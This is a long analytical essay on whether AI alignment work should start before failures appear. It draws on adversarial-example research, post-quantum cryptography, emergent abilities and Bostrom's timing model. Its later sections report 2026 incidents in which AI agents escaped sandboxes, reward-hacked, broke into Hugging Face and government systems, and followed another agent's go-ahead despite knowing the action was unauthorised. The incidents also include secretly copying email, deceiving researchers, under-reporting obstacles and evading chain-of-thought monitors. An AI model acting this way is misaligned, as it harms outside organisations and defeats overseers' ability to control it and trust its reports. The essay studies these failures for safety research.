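An average relevance of 0.1 can come about in different ways. If every early project keeps a tenth of its value, the team is sure to miss the three-year target. If instead one team in ten guesses the problem correctly and keeps all the value of its early work, while the rest keep nothing, each team has a 10% chance of reaching five relevant years. Ten teams guessing independently would then have a 65% chance that at least one was right, using 40 early team-years in total. Low average relevance is therefore less discouraging when it comes from all-or-nothing guesses that several teams can make independently.

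A year of early work is worthwhile if qH > C, where H is the harm avoided for each year sooner that the method is ready and C is the value of the best other use of a team's year. At q = 0.1, H must be more than ten times C, which is easy to believe of a catastrophe. But Ord and Hanson would say that the best other use of the team, or its money, is better-aimed work on the same catastrophe later, so C is large too.

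### Tiny changes to images

Nobody knows q in advance, but some past guesses are old enough to judge. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for people to notice could make an image-recognition model misclassify an image. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph that a model classified as a tabby cat with 88% confidence and, after a tiny change, as guacamole with 99% confidence.

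Researchers turned this into a game with exact rules. The attacker receives an image x with the correct label y and adds a change δ, of size below a limit ε, to make the model's error L(x + δ, y) as large as possible. A common limit was 8 steps of brightness per pixel on a scale of 255. The defender tries to build a model that still answers correctly.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers that used these rules, many of them presented as security research. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers make images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a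 stop sign can knock the sign over. The limit ε was also a poor measure of what people notice, since moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change.

Carlini estimates that researchers wrote over nine thousand papers on this problem in ten years. On a standard set of small images, the best accuracy under attack rose until 2020 and then levelled off. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, called the problem largely unsolved.

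By then the most important attacks were on language models, and they followed different rules from attacks on image models. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb can type anything, at any length, and can also retrain the model if its weights are public. The image work carried over unevenly.

| Product of the image research | Use against attacks on language models |
|---|---|
| The finding that capable models fail on inputs an attacker chooses | Holds fully |
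| Automatic search for attacks, by following the model's gradient | Weak, because text changes in discrete steps; human experts still find better attacks |
| Training a model on attacks against it | In use, but mainly against attacks that people already know |
| Proof that no change smaller than ε alters the answer | Little, because there is no natural limit on the input |
| Testing a defence with an attacker who knows how it works | Still the right standard, but much harder to meet |

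The defences therefore had little relevance, but the knowledge of how to test them had much more. Even the warning did not reach everyone. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argued that the most advanced systems were still vulnerable to attack and that the safety community had often assumed the problem would solve itself.

The difficulty of predicting future problems explains only part of this loss, because researchers could have made a better guess at the time by looking at who was attacking existing systems. Spam filters and malware detectors had real attackers long before 2018. Gilmer and colleagues also listed attackers with no limit on their input among the cases worth studying, a description that fits a person typing into a chatbot.

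The image problem also has defenders. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues gave a reason unrelated to security for studying it. Models that beat people on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing on altered ones, which shows how differently models and people reach their answers. Rando and colleagues still recommend small, exactly defined problems because researchers can measure progress on them. They argue that if a field can't solve those, it has little hope of solving vaguer and harder ones.

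The waste in this case also had two causes, because the guess about attackers was poor and the problem was hard. A solution might have carried over better than thousands of failed attempts did. Much of the pessimism also comes from Carlini, who gave the talk, co-wrote both papers just mentioned and helped break many of the failed defences. However, other researchers can check the failures by rerunning his attacks.

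### MIRI's stalled programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky and Soares helped lead, is a less clear case. In 2017 it began looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and for forms of machine reasoning that people could easily see into. Soares said he was most excited about an attempt to build AI that people could align without relying on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that this project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work.

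MIRI's project was not clearly a wrong guess, even though the leading AI systems of the following years all came from gradient descent. MIRI had been trying to supply an alternative, which is different from predicting that the world would adopt one. Soares did not know whether the project had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory, and only the last would clearly count as a wrong guess about the problem.

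Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work carried over into later research, because MIRI kept most of it private by default. MIRI said it might use some of the theory in later plans, and a few of its staff kept trying to rescue the project. Unpublished work has almost no relevance to anyone else, even if the guess behind it was good.

Soares stopped partly because the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left. Starting early still helped, because MIRI spent almost four years finding out that its approach was not working and had time to try another. A team that makes the same mistake after the failure has appeared may not have that time.

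### Post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographers have also prepared for a failure that hasn't happened yet, but they knew what it would be. The encryption that protects most online communication relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them, so cryptographers knew which systems such a machine would break before anyone had built one.

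Imagine learning that someone will soon invent a lock pick that opens any door. Most people would change their locks before the first break-in, as Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, pointed out. The same author's *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) has the subtitle "will we be ready?", and the test associated with Mosca answers that question with three numbers:

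- x is the number of years for which data must stay secret.
- y is the number of years it takes to replace the existing encryption.
- z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break it.

Suppose data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and a machine that can break it is z years away. If x + y > z, some data will become readable too soon. The secrecy period counts because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. If x is 10, y is 8 and z is 15, messages sent in the last three years before the switch will become readable before their ten years are up.

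This is the lead-time argument with a negative warning window. The lead time L is y. The harm extends to data sent up to x years before the machine appears, so the warning window W is −x. The necessary head start, L − W, is therefore x + y.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on post-quantum encryption in 2012. Its formal call for algorithms, *Announcing Request for Nominations for Public-Key Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms* (2016), came out on 20 December 2016 and set a deadline of 30 November 2017. Cryptographers sent in 82 submissions, according to a NIST presentation (2020). Of these, 69 entered the first round of analysis, and 26 candidates went on to the second in 2019. NIST finished its main standards on 13 August 2024 (*NIST Releases Post-Quantum Encryption Standards*, 2024), more than seven and a half years after the formal call and about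 twelve years after the project began.

NIST had planned to spend three to five years on analysis and publish draft standards two years later, between late 2022 and late 2024, and the work kept roughly to schedule. Adoption adds more time. NIST (2024) urged system administrators to start at once "because full integration will take time."

Two NIST cryptographers, Chen and Moody, predicted in their presentation *Tango with Quantum* that the debate over whether it was too early to prepare for quantum computers would never end. They quoted Mosca's estimate from April 2015, which gave a 1 in 7 chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key encryption by 2026, and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. On those odds, a message sent in 2021 that had to stay secret for ten years had an even chance of becoming readable within that time, and there was no finished standard to protect it when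 it was sent.

Cryptographers had several advantages that alignment researchers lack. They knew what the attacker's machine would be able to do. Their new algorithms ran on ordinary computers, so other cryptographers could spend years trying to break them before any quantum computer existed. They could also agree on what counted as a successful attack. Even so, they could not be sure which algorithms would hold. NIST kept evaluating backups based on a different type of mathematical problem, and in 2022 it asked for more digital signature proposals.

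An alignment researcher has to start from a verbal description of the failure, such as "the model behaves well only when it recognises a test". How the failure arises may depend on how developers build and train a model that does not exist yet, and nobody can test a method on that model. Rando and colleagues point out that even for today's chatbots, "harmful" output has no formal definition. Post-quantum cryptography shows that starting more than a decade ahead can be sensible when people know the failure exactly. It therefore supports early alignment work only where researchers can state the problem with similar precision.

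### False confidence

The worst case considered so far is q = 0, where the early work is wasted. But a method that only seems to work can cause harm, because developers may rely on it and release a system they would otherwise have held back. Suppose a year of early work has probability p of producing such a method, and that trusting it causes harm D. The value of that year before costs is then qH − pD, which can be negative.

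The image research produced many such methods. By 2018, Carlini and others had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. In his talk, Carlini demonstrates the problem on a later defence from a leading computer-security conference. The model classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, and its accuracy rose to nearly 100% when he ran the inventors' own attack. An attack should lower accuracy, so he changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

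The mistakes also recur. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*, Carlini describes a series of accepted defences that only made adversarial examples harder for the usual attack to find, the same flaw that had defeated a set of defences in 2018. The inventors knew of the flaw and argued at length that their defences did not have it, but all of them did.

Defences are harder to test on language models. Carlini says he can find out in two days whether an image defence works, and he doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous question and then answer it when the user rephrases it as a bedtime story. Researchers often use a second AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence which filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

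One reply to the worry about false confidence is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. A better reply is that waiting also risks false confidence, because a method that researchers rush out in the year after a failure appears gets less testing than one that others have attacked for five years. People caught the false defences for images because the field had existed long enough for some of them to become expert at breaking defences. False confidence is therefore a strong objection to early methods that nobody can check, but a weaker one to early work in general.

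### Neglect of other problems

Researchers who prepare for future failures are not working on present ones. In 2019 Hanson thought it was a good time to work on hackers, computer security and deepfakes, because people already faced those problems. But he complained more about the neglect of other futures. He said AI risk took up far too much of the attention of the few people willing to think seriously about the future, and that they should divide their effort among scenarios roughly by probability, with some allowance for extreme consequences. He worried much less about how many academics worked on AI risk.

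Robert Long, one of the interviewers, raised with Hanson the common reply that AI deserves more than its share because it may be the only identified risk that could destroy everything of value. Hanson called this hyperbole, since anything that kills everybody would also destroy everything of value. He also doubted that people can tell how extreme a scenario is before they have explored it.

A more practical question is whether moving researchers to present harms would reduce those harms. Hanson himself would accept about 100 people thinking ahead, and a field that small takes few people from other work. The Singapore Consensus suggests that present harms also persist partly because too few companies are willing to use existing methods. Some methods developed for guessed future problems also help with present ones, as RLHF did. These defenses of early work get weaker as the field grows, because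 each additional specialist in distant failures could have worked on fraud or unsafe medical advice instead.

A wrong guess can also reduce public trust. Hanson compared AI risk to space colonisation, whose enthusiasts have announced for 50 years that its time has come. By the time they are right, he said, people may have stopped listening. Long replied that most people in AI safety claim only a small chance of something very bad. Hanson thought 100 experts could keep to that message, but not with 100,000 fans talking alongside them. He said that someone who warns that a pipe will break soon loses credibility if it holds, while someone who warns only that it could break does not. Mosca gave a 1 in 7 chance of a break in encryption by 2026, so he likewise keeps his credibility if none happens.

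## Will a failure show itself early enough to be fixed?

Hanson's advice to save the money and wait works only if problems become visible early enough to be fixed with that money, so the warning window W must be at least as long as the lead time L.

### Reasons to expect a long window

Hanson bases his confidence on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. He told AI Impacts that if AI arrived all at once, two centuries from now on average, it would have a half-percent chance of arriving in any given year, and that might be reason enough to prepare immediately. But he thinks progress comes in much smaller pieces. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small share of the total gain. Citations to academic papers have the same distribution in every field, and the few most-cited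 papers collect a relatively small share. He accepted that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, was a lump, but thought it was no larger than others in 70 years of computing.

An online reply, *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, disputes the citation evidence. The Poincaré conjecture, a famous mathematical problem, went unproven for 100 years until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. He built on ideas from the 1980s, so progress looks gradual in hindsight, but nobody knew beforehand how close those ideas were to a proof. Citations in mathematics are distributed much as they are in other fields, so that pattern can't rule out surprises of this kind.

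Lumpiness also doesn't measure how fast progress is. Suppose progress is perfectly smooth, and a failure becomes visible when AI has covered 90% of the distance to a dangerous level. W is ten years if the whole distance takes the century that Hanson expected, but only six months if it takes five years. Hanson's evidence therefore supports a long window only when combined with his long timeline.

Some alignment researchers expect a long window for a different reason. They think milder failures with the same underlying cause will come before any catastrophic one, so developers can find, understand and remove the cause. They argue that even a system that works against its overseers must at some point have learned that doing so is to its advantage, and people could notice it then. Critics answer that a system may pursue a rough approximation of what people want without causing trouble until it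 is capable enough to exploit the difference.

The two sides also disagree about whether developers would remove the cause of a failure or only patch the symptom. The reply to Hanson describes a decade or two in which AI improves gradually and accidents get worse every year. Each time, people propose fixes that either fail or make the system less useful, so developers keep experimenting with the more powerful designs. They can study a misbehaving system and still not know how to repair it. In this story, W could be 20 years and still be shorter than L.

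### Do new abilities arrive suddenly?

A long window also requires weak versions of a dangerous ability to appear before the strong one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that didn't seem to develop this way, and calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. For LaMDA, a similar model from Google, the jump came at 68 billion, so knowing one threshold would not have revealed the other.

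People can also misjudge why a model lacks an ability. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible. PaLM, a later Google model without the major design changes they had proposed, did better than chance at 540 billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. All-or-nothing scores produce apparent jumps, while smoother scores show steady, predictable improvement. For example, suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the attack. The attack then succeeds with probability p¹⁰. If p rises by ten percentage points a year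 from 50% to 90%, the attack's success rate goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and then 34.9%.

| Year | Success on each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 90% | 34.9% |

Someone who counts only completed attacks sees almost nothing for two years, while someone who scores the individual steps sees the same gain every year and can extrapolate it. The harm still depends on completed attacks, shown in the right-hand column, so the danger rises abruptly even though a smooth measure exists. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore implies earlier warning only for people who know which steps to measure.

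Wei and colleagues had already checked a smoother measure, the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, on six tasks. It improved while the scores were still at chance level, but it did not let them predict when the scores would jump.

Later studies found that some jumps in performance remain when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two broad exams during training. Two continuous measures still improved sharply once the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among the cases where a jump remains. It also criticises a strict test that counts a jump only if the total gain is at least 100 times the median gain between neighbouring models. Four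 models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5 on that test, though most people would call the last step sudden.

Chance also affects whether and when a model learns an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained from different random starting points fell into two clusters, one that had learned a task and one that had not, even under a continuous measure. A clean result from one training run is therefore weak evidence about the next. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that when a model learns within a run is also random. It also found that intervening on a few of a model's internal components could bring out an ability before it arose naturally, which might one day give developers advance notice.

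*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure or a mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps in ability, and that others are real. It lists predicting a threshold from small-scale measurements as an open problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports that researchers can predict a model's general error well but its particular abilities badly.

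Some abilities also appear without a new model. Bengio and colleagues note that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Tests before release can therefore miss abilities that users later learn to bring out.

A sudden threshold is less dangerous when people understand it. Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor by stacking uranium in layers. The pile could not sustain a chain reaction at 56 layers, but at 57 the reaction would have grown out of control if left alone. Fermi knew from theory and constant measurement at which layer this would happen, and he had control rods ready. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting when AI models will gain new abilities.

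### Failures that hide themselves

Measurement also fails if a model behaves differently when people are measuring it. Suppose training has given a model an aim that its developers did not intend, and the model can plan ahead. Training will change the aim if the model acts on it, but the model can keep the aim by behaving as the developers want during training, then pursue it after release. Its test results would be good until the harm begins, so W would be close to zero.

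This would happen only if several things went wrong together. It isn't clear why training would give a model one fixed aim of this kind, and a model might learn what its developers reward long before it could make such plans. But a milder version, in which a model behaves better when it expects to be checked, needs much less planning.

Holden Karnofsky gives four reasons why good results can mislead in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes.

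- A model may have learned to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping through seven Tour de France wins.
- A model that behaves well while people control it may not do so once it has power over them.
- Current models may be too weak to show the behaviour that researchers want to study.
- Future models may be so much more capable than people that no present test is informative.

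Karnofsky compares the second problem to Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to control emissions only during laboratory tests. On the road they emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and by understanding the device that recognised the tests. The equivalent of the road test would be to give an AI a real opportunity to take control, which nobody can do safely. Understanding the equivalent device in an AI would require interpretability methods that researchers are still developing.

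His third reason has weakened since he wrote, because current models now show some of the behaviour, most clearly in recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first anecdote to Claude 3 Opus in 2024, which remarked during a task that someone might have inserted a sentence to see whether it was paying attention. Claude 3.7 Sonnet later reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed this awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training.

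A model's ability to recognise tests could mislead developers about how often it fails. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use and in tests it does not recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 20% to 80%, the failure rate developers measure falls from 8% to 2%, although users still encounter the failure 10% of the time.

The real effect may be smaller, since a model can mention a test without changing its behaviour, or larger, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers are therefore also looking inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with public weights and found a signal for "this is a test" in the internal activity of every one. In the models with public training checkpoints, the signal existed before any fine-tuning, grew during training on example answers,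 and then stayed stable. Developers therefore could not avoid test awareness just by doing less safety training. But if they can read the signal, they may be able to discount results from tests that a model has recognised.

The trend has continued in the newest models. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

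### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 allow a rough measurement of W. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models escaped their sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to have no internet access, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

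| Event | Date | Days since an agent first reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a note for other agents | May 12 | −14 |
| An agent reaches the internet; a team at OpenAI notices such activity in late May | May 26 | 0 |
| OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | July 5 | 40 |
| OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected service; agents regain internet access | July 8 | 43 |
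| The attack on Hugging Face begins | July 11 | 46 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | July 16 | 51 |
| An OpenAI security alert leads to the agents | July 19 | 54 |
| OpenAI discloses its involvement | July 21 | 56 |
| OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | August 18 | 84 |
| OpenAI describes new monitoring rules | August 26 | 92 |

Warning signs therefore appeared more than six weeks before the attack. The team that saw them did not get a warning to the people who handled the July outage, who did not know about the agents' message board. They treated the outage as an ordinary security fault, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The agents were back on the internet the day the rebuilding finished. The pessimists had predicted that a fix would remove only the symptom, but they expected it to take years to fail, and this one failed within days.

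Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 16 whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A safeguard also slowed the response. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs because they contained real attack commands, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model with public weights instead.

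People had predicted the broad type of failure. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario "the industry has been forecasting", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their tests, a form of reward hacking. Researchers had known of reward hacking for a decade, since a program in a boat-racing game learned to go in circles collecting targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI was less prepared for agents that adopted one another's goals. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". OpenAI is now developing training to counter this.

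OpenAI also already had monitors that read models' chains of thought. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for its August system, which researchers had improved with hindsight to better spot this behaviour, so the July version might have done worse. OpenAI also found that agents compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often when it ran them with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT.

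The monitoring research had been done, but the method had not been fully adopted. OpenAI took 38 days from the July alert to announce a rule that such monitoring must cover all tool-using training and evaluation of its most capable models. If it had started on May 26 and worked at the same speed, it would have announced the rule on July 3, eight days before the attack. It probably would not have worked that fast in response to one odd observation in May. Still, six weeks was enough time to extend an existing method, though far too little to invent one.

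The incident also complicates the worry about test awareness, because the agents knew they were in an evaluation and behaved worse as a result. Most already had the correct answer, but some had read online that the grader also checked how a model found it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. The agents discussed all this in plain words that monitors could have read. This supports the view that failures will be visible, though only as long as models keep writing such things down.

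### Later incidents

On September 20 another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training 11 days later, on October 1. It announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

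GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a failure caught before release. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). By November, OpenAI had released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. The replacement did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI had therefore avoided releasing a worse model without clearly solving the problem of honest reporting.

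Other failures took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching health spending got into an Australian government website on June 18 and then into three more government systems. OpenAI reported this to the Australian authorities almost three months later, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework in September. On October 16, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By late October, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

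These delays weaken the assumption that a failure is visible once it occurs. OpenAI found many of the incidents by reviewing past activity after July, which shows that searching for failures works. It is hard to tell how much of the rise in reported incidents comes from worse behaviour rather than closer inspection.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company overlooked earlier warnings of agents escaping and had acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026). OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and objects that the lawsuit singles it out for risks the whole industry faces. If the allegation is correct, the warnings came early enough, but the company did not act on them.

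Two days later OpenAI disclosed another incident, which Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI thinks the cause might be training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads. If so, the remedy for one failure caused another, and the time available to notice and fix the second failure began only once the remedy was in use.

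### How long is the window?

The length of W depends on how broadly people describe the failure.

| Failure | First clear sight | Serious harm | Warning window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models cheat to earn reward | About 2016 | July 2026 | About 10 years |
| Agents escape their sandboxes | Late May 2026 | July 2026 | About 6 weeks |
| A swarm of agents takes over the internet | July 2026 | March to September 2027, if Amodei is right | 8 to 14 months |

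The last row uses a forecast that Amodei published in September. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said this could happen, not that it will, and he was arguing for slower development. The first two rows also favor the short-window side by counting the Hugging Face attack as serious harm, since the agents obtained only limited private data.

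Hanson can cite the first row, where researchers saw reward hacking in a toy setting ten years before it caused a break-in. They had that decade to work on the problem, but it was not enough. Either the full lead time for this problem exceeds ten years, or too few people worked on it, or companies did not use what the researchers had learned. OpenAI left monitors switched off, which supports the last explanation for this attack, but not for the cheating itself, which became more frequent during training.

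The other rows support Steinhardt and Yudkowsky. Six weeks is only enough time to switch on something that already exists. A window of 8 to 14 months would have been enough for constitutional classifiers, which went from paper to product within a year, but not for RLHF, which took almost five years.

AI failures may also become harder to recognize as agents spread. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's belief that superintelligence could be responsible. Investigators instead found a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. A developer who sees an odd event has to distinguish it from many ordinary faults like these, and doing so uses up part of W.

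## Would the same work go faster if done later?

A few weeks or months of warning is too little time to develop a method that takes years. But past lead times come from small teams who often had to wait for capable models. If the same work took only months in 2030, people could wait for the failure and still finish in time. Someone who expects this can accept that failures come with little warning and yet reject the lead-time argument.

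A speed-up rarely reaches every step of a project. If a fraction f of the work goes s times faster, the lead time falls to

L × (1 − f + f/s).

In the running example, L is six years and the warning window is two. A tenfold speed-up on 80% of the work cuts the six years to about 1.7, which fits within the window. The same speed-up on half of the work leaves 3.3 years, and even an unlimited speed-up on that half would leave three. Waiting can succeed only if at least two-thirds of the work gets faster.

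### More researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers holds back alignment today, because there are far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. A larger field would ease that shortage, but only as far as people can share the work. If ten people would need six years to finish a method, forty would need 1.5 years if the work divided perfectly, but three years if quadrupling the staff only doubled the rate of progress. In the second case, they would miss a two-year window.

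Growth in the number of researchers also makes present work look small. If that number doubles every three years, half of all the work done by any date was done in the preceding three years. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes people who conclude that "most of the relevant AI-safety work will be done at crunch time" and that present work is marginal. Its author suspects they lack ideas, but grants that their view has some logic if AI systems come to do most of the research.

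Early work can be valuable even if it is a small share of the total, because each extra person adds more to a small field than to a large one. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, an extra person in a field of 100 adds twice as much as in a field of 400. Working early in the smaller field is therefore better if relevance q is above 0.5. The field's growth also depends on earlier work, since newcomers need experienced people to train them and well-described problems to start on. A company that hired 300 people the month after a failure would have to find supervisors for them.

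### Bostrom's model of optimal timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety work to speed up most when researchers can study the real system. In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he considers when people should launch an AI that might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. He likens the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

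Waiting lowers the risk of the launch, but people die in the meantime. Let P be the current risk, r the proportional rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). In the simplest version of the model, waiting longer pays as long as

rP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

Waiting is better than launching as long as the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe is greater than the yearly chance of dying and so missing a launch that would have gone well, minus a small allowance for the time lived before launch. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, it is best to wait until the risk is down to about 19%. That takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50% and eight months from 20%. From 5%, it is best to launch at once.

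Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Before a capable system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and develop theory. Once they have it, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own research, until the easy discoveries run out. The table gives one of his eight scenarios, and the last column shows what it implies for a starting risk of 50%.

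| Phase | Length | Fall in risk per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no capable system yet | 5 years | 5% | 38.7% |
| 2a: first months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% | 27.0% |
| 2b: fast progress continues | 1 year | 25% | 20.2% |
| 2c: easy discoveries used up | 5 years | 5% | 15.6% |
| 2d: slow fundamental research | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The 1.3 years of phases 2a and 2b reduce the risk as much as almost 13 years at the pace of phase 1. In this scenario the best pause before launch lasts 1.3 years if the starting risk is 50%, and about nine months if it is 20%. With longer pauses, the additional deaths during the wait outweigh the benefit of the slower safety work.

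If people can also choose how fast they reach the capable system, the best plan in the model at either starting risk is to skip phase 1 and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this plan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch then comes 3.7 years before the capable system would otherwise have existed. At a starting risk of 80%, the best plan is to pause for 2.2 years without rushing first.

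The burst of progress in phase 2a is an assumption, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The history of RLHF gives this assumption some support, because researchers improved the method quickly once they had good language models. But OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra to study, and the model it released instead still left known obstacles out of its reports.

The model also counts only the interests of people who already exist, so it gives heavy weight to deaths during the wait and none to the loss of future generations. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays could be best for humanity if they lower the risk of extinction. Even for existing people, the best length of pause depends on how fast they are dying. If medicine cut death rates to the post-launch level as soon as the capable system existed,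 the best pause at a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. The model assumes that someone can hold back a finished system, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

His advice concerns when to launch, and it gives researchers no reason to stay idle before then. If work in phases 1 and 2c reduces the risk by 10% a year instead of 5%, the best pause from a starting risk of 20% falls from about nine months to under four. Early and late reductions multiply in the model, so a 23% cut in phase 1 makes the final risk 23% lower than it would otherwise be, whatever happens afterwards. This would overstate the value of early work that only found what the first weeks with the real system would have shown anyway. Early work is worth most on questions that the real system would not answer quickly.

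### AI systems as alignment researchers

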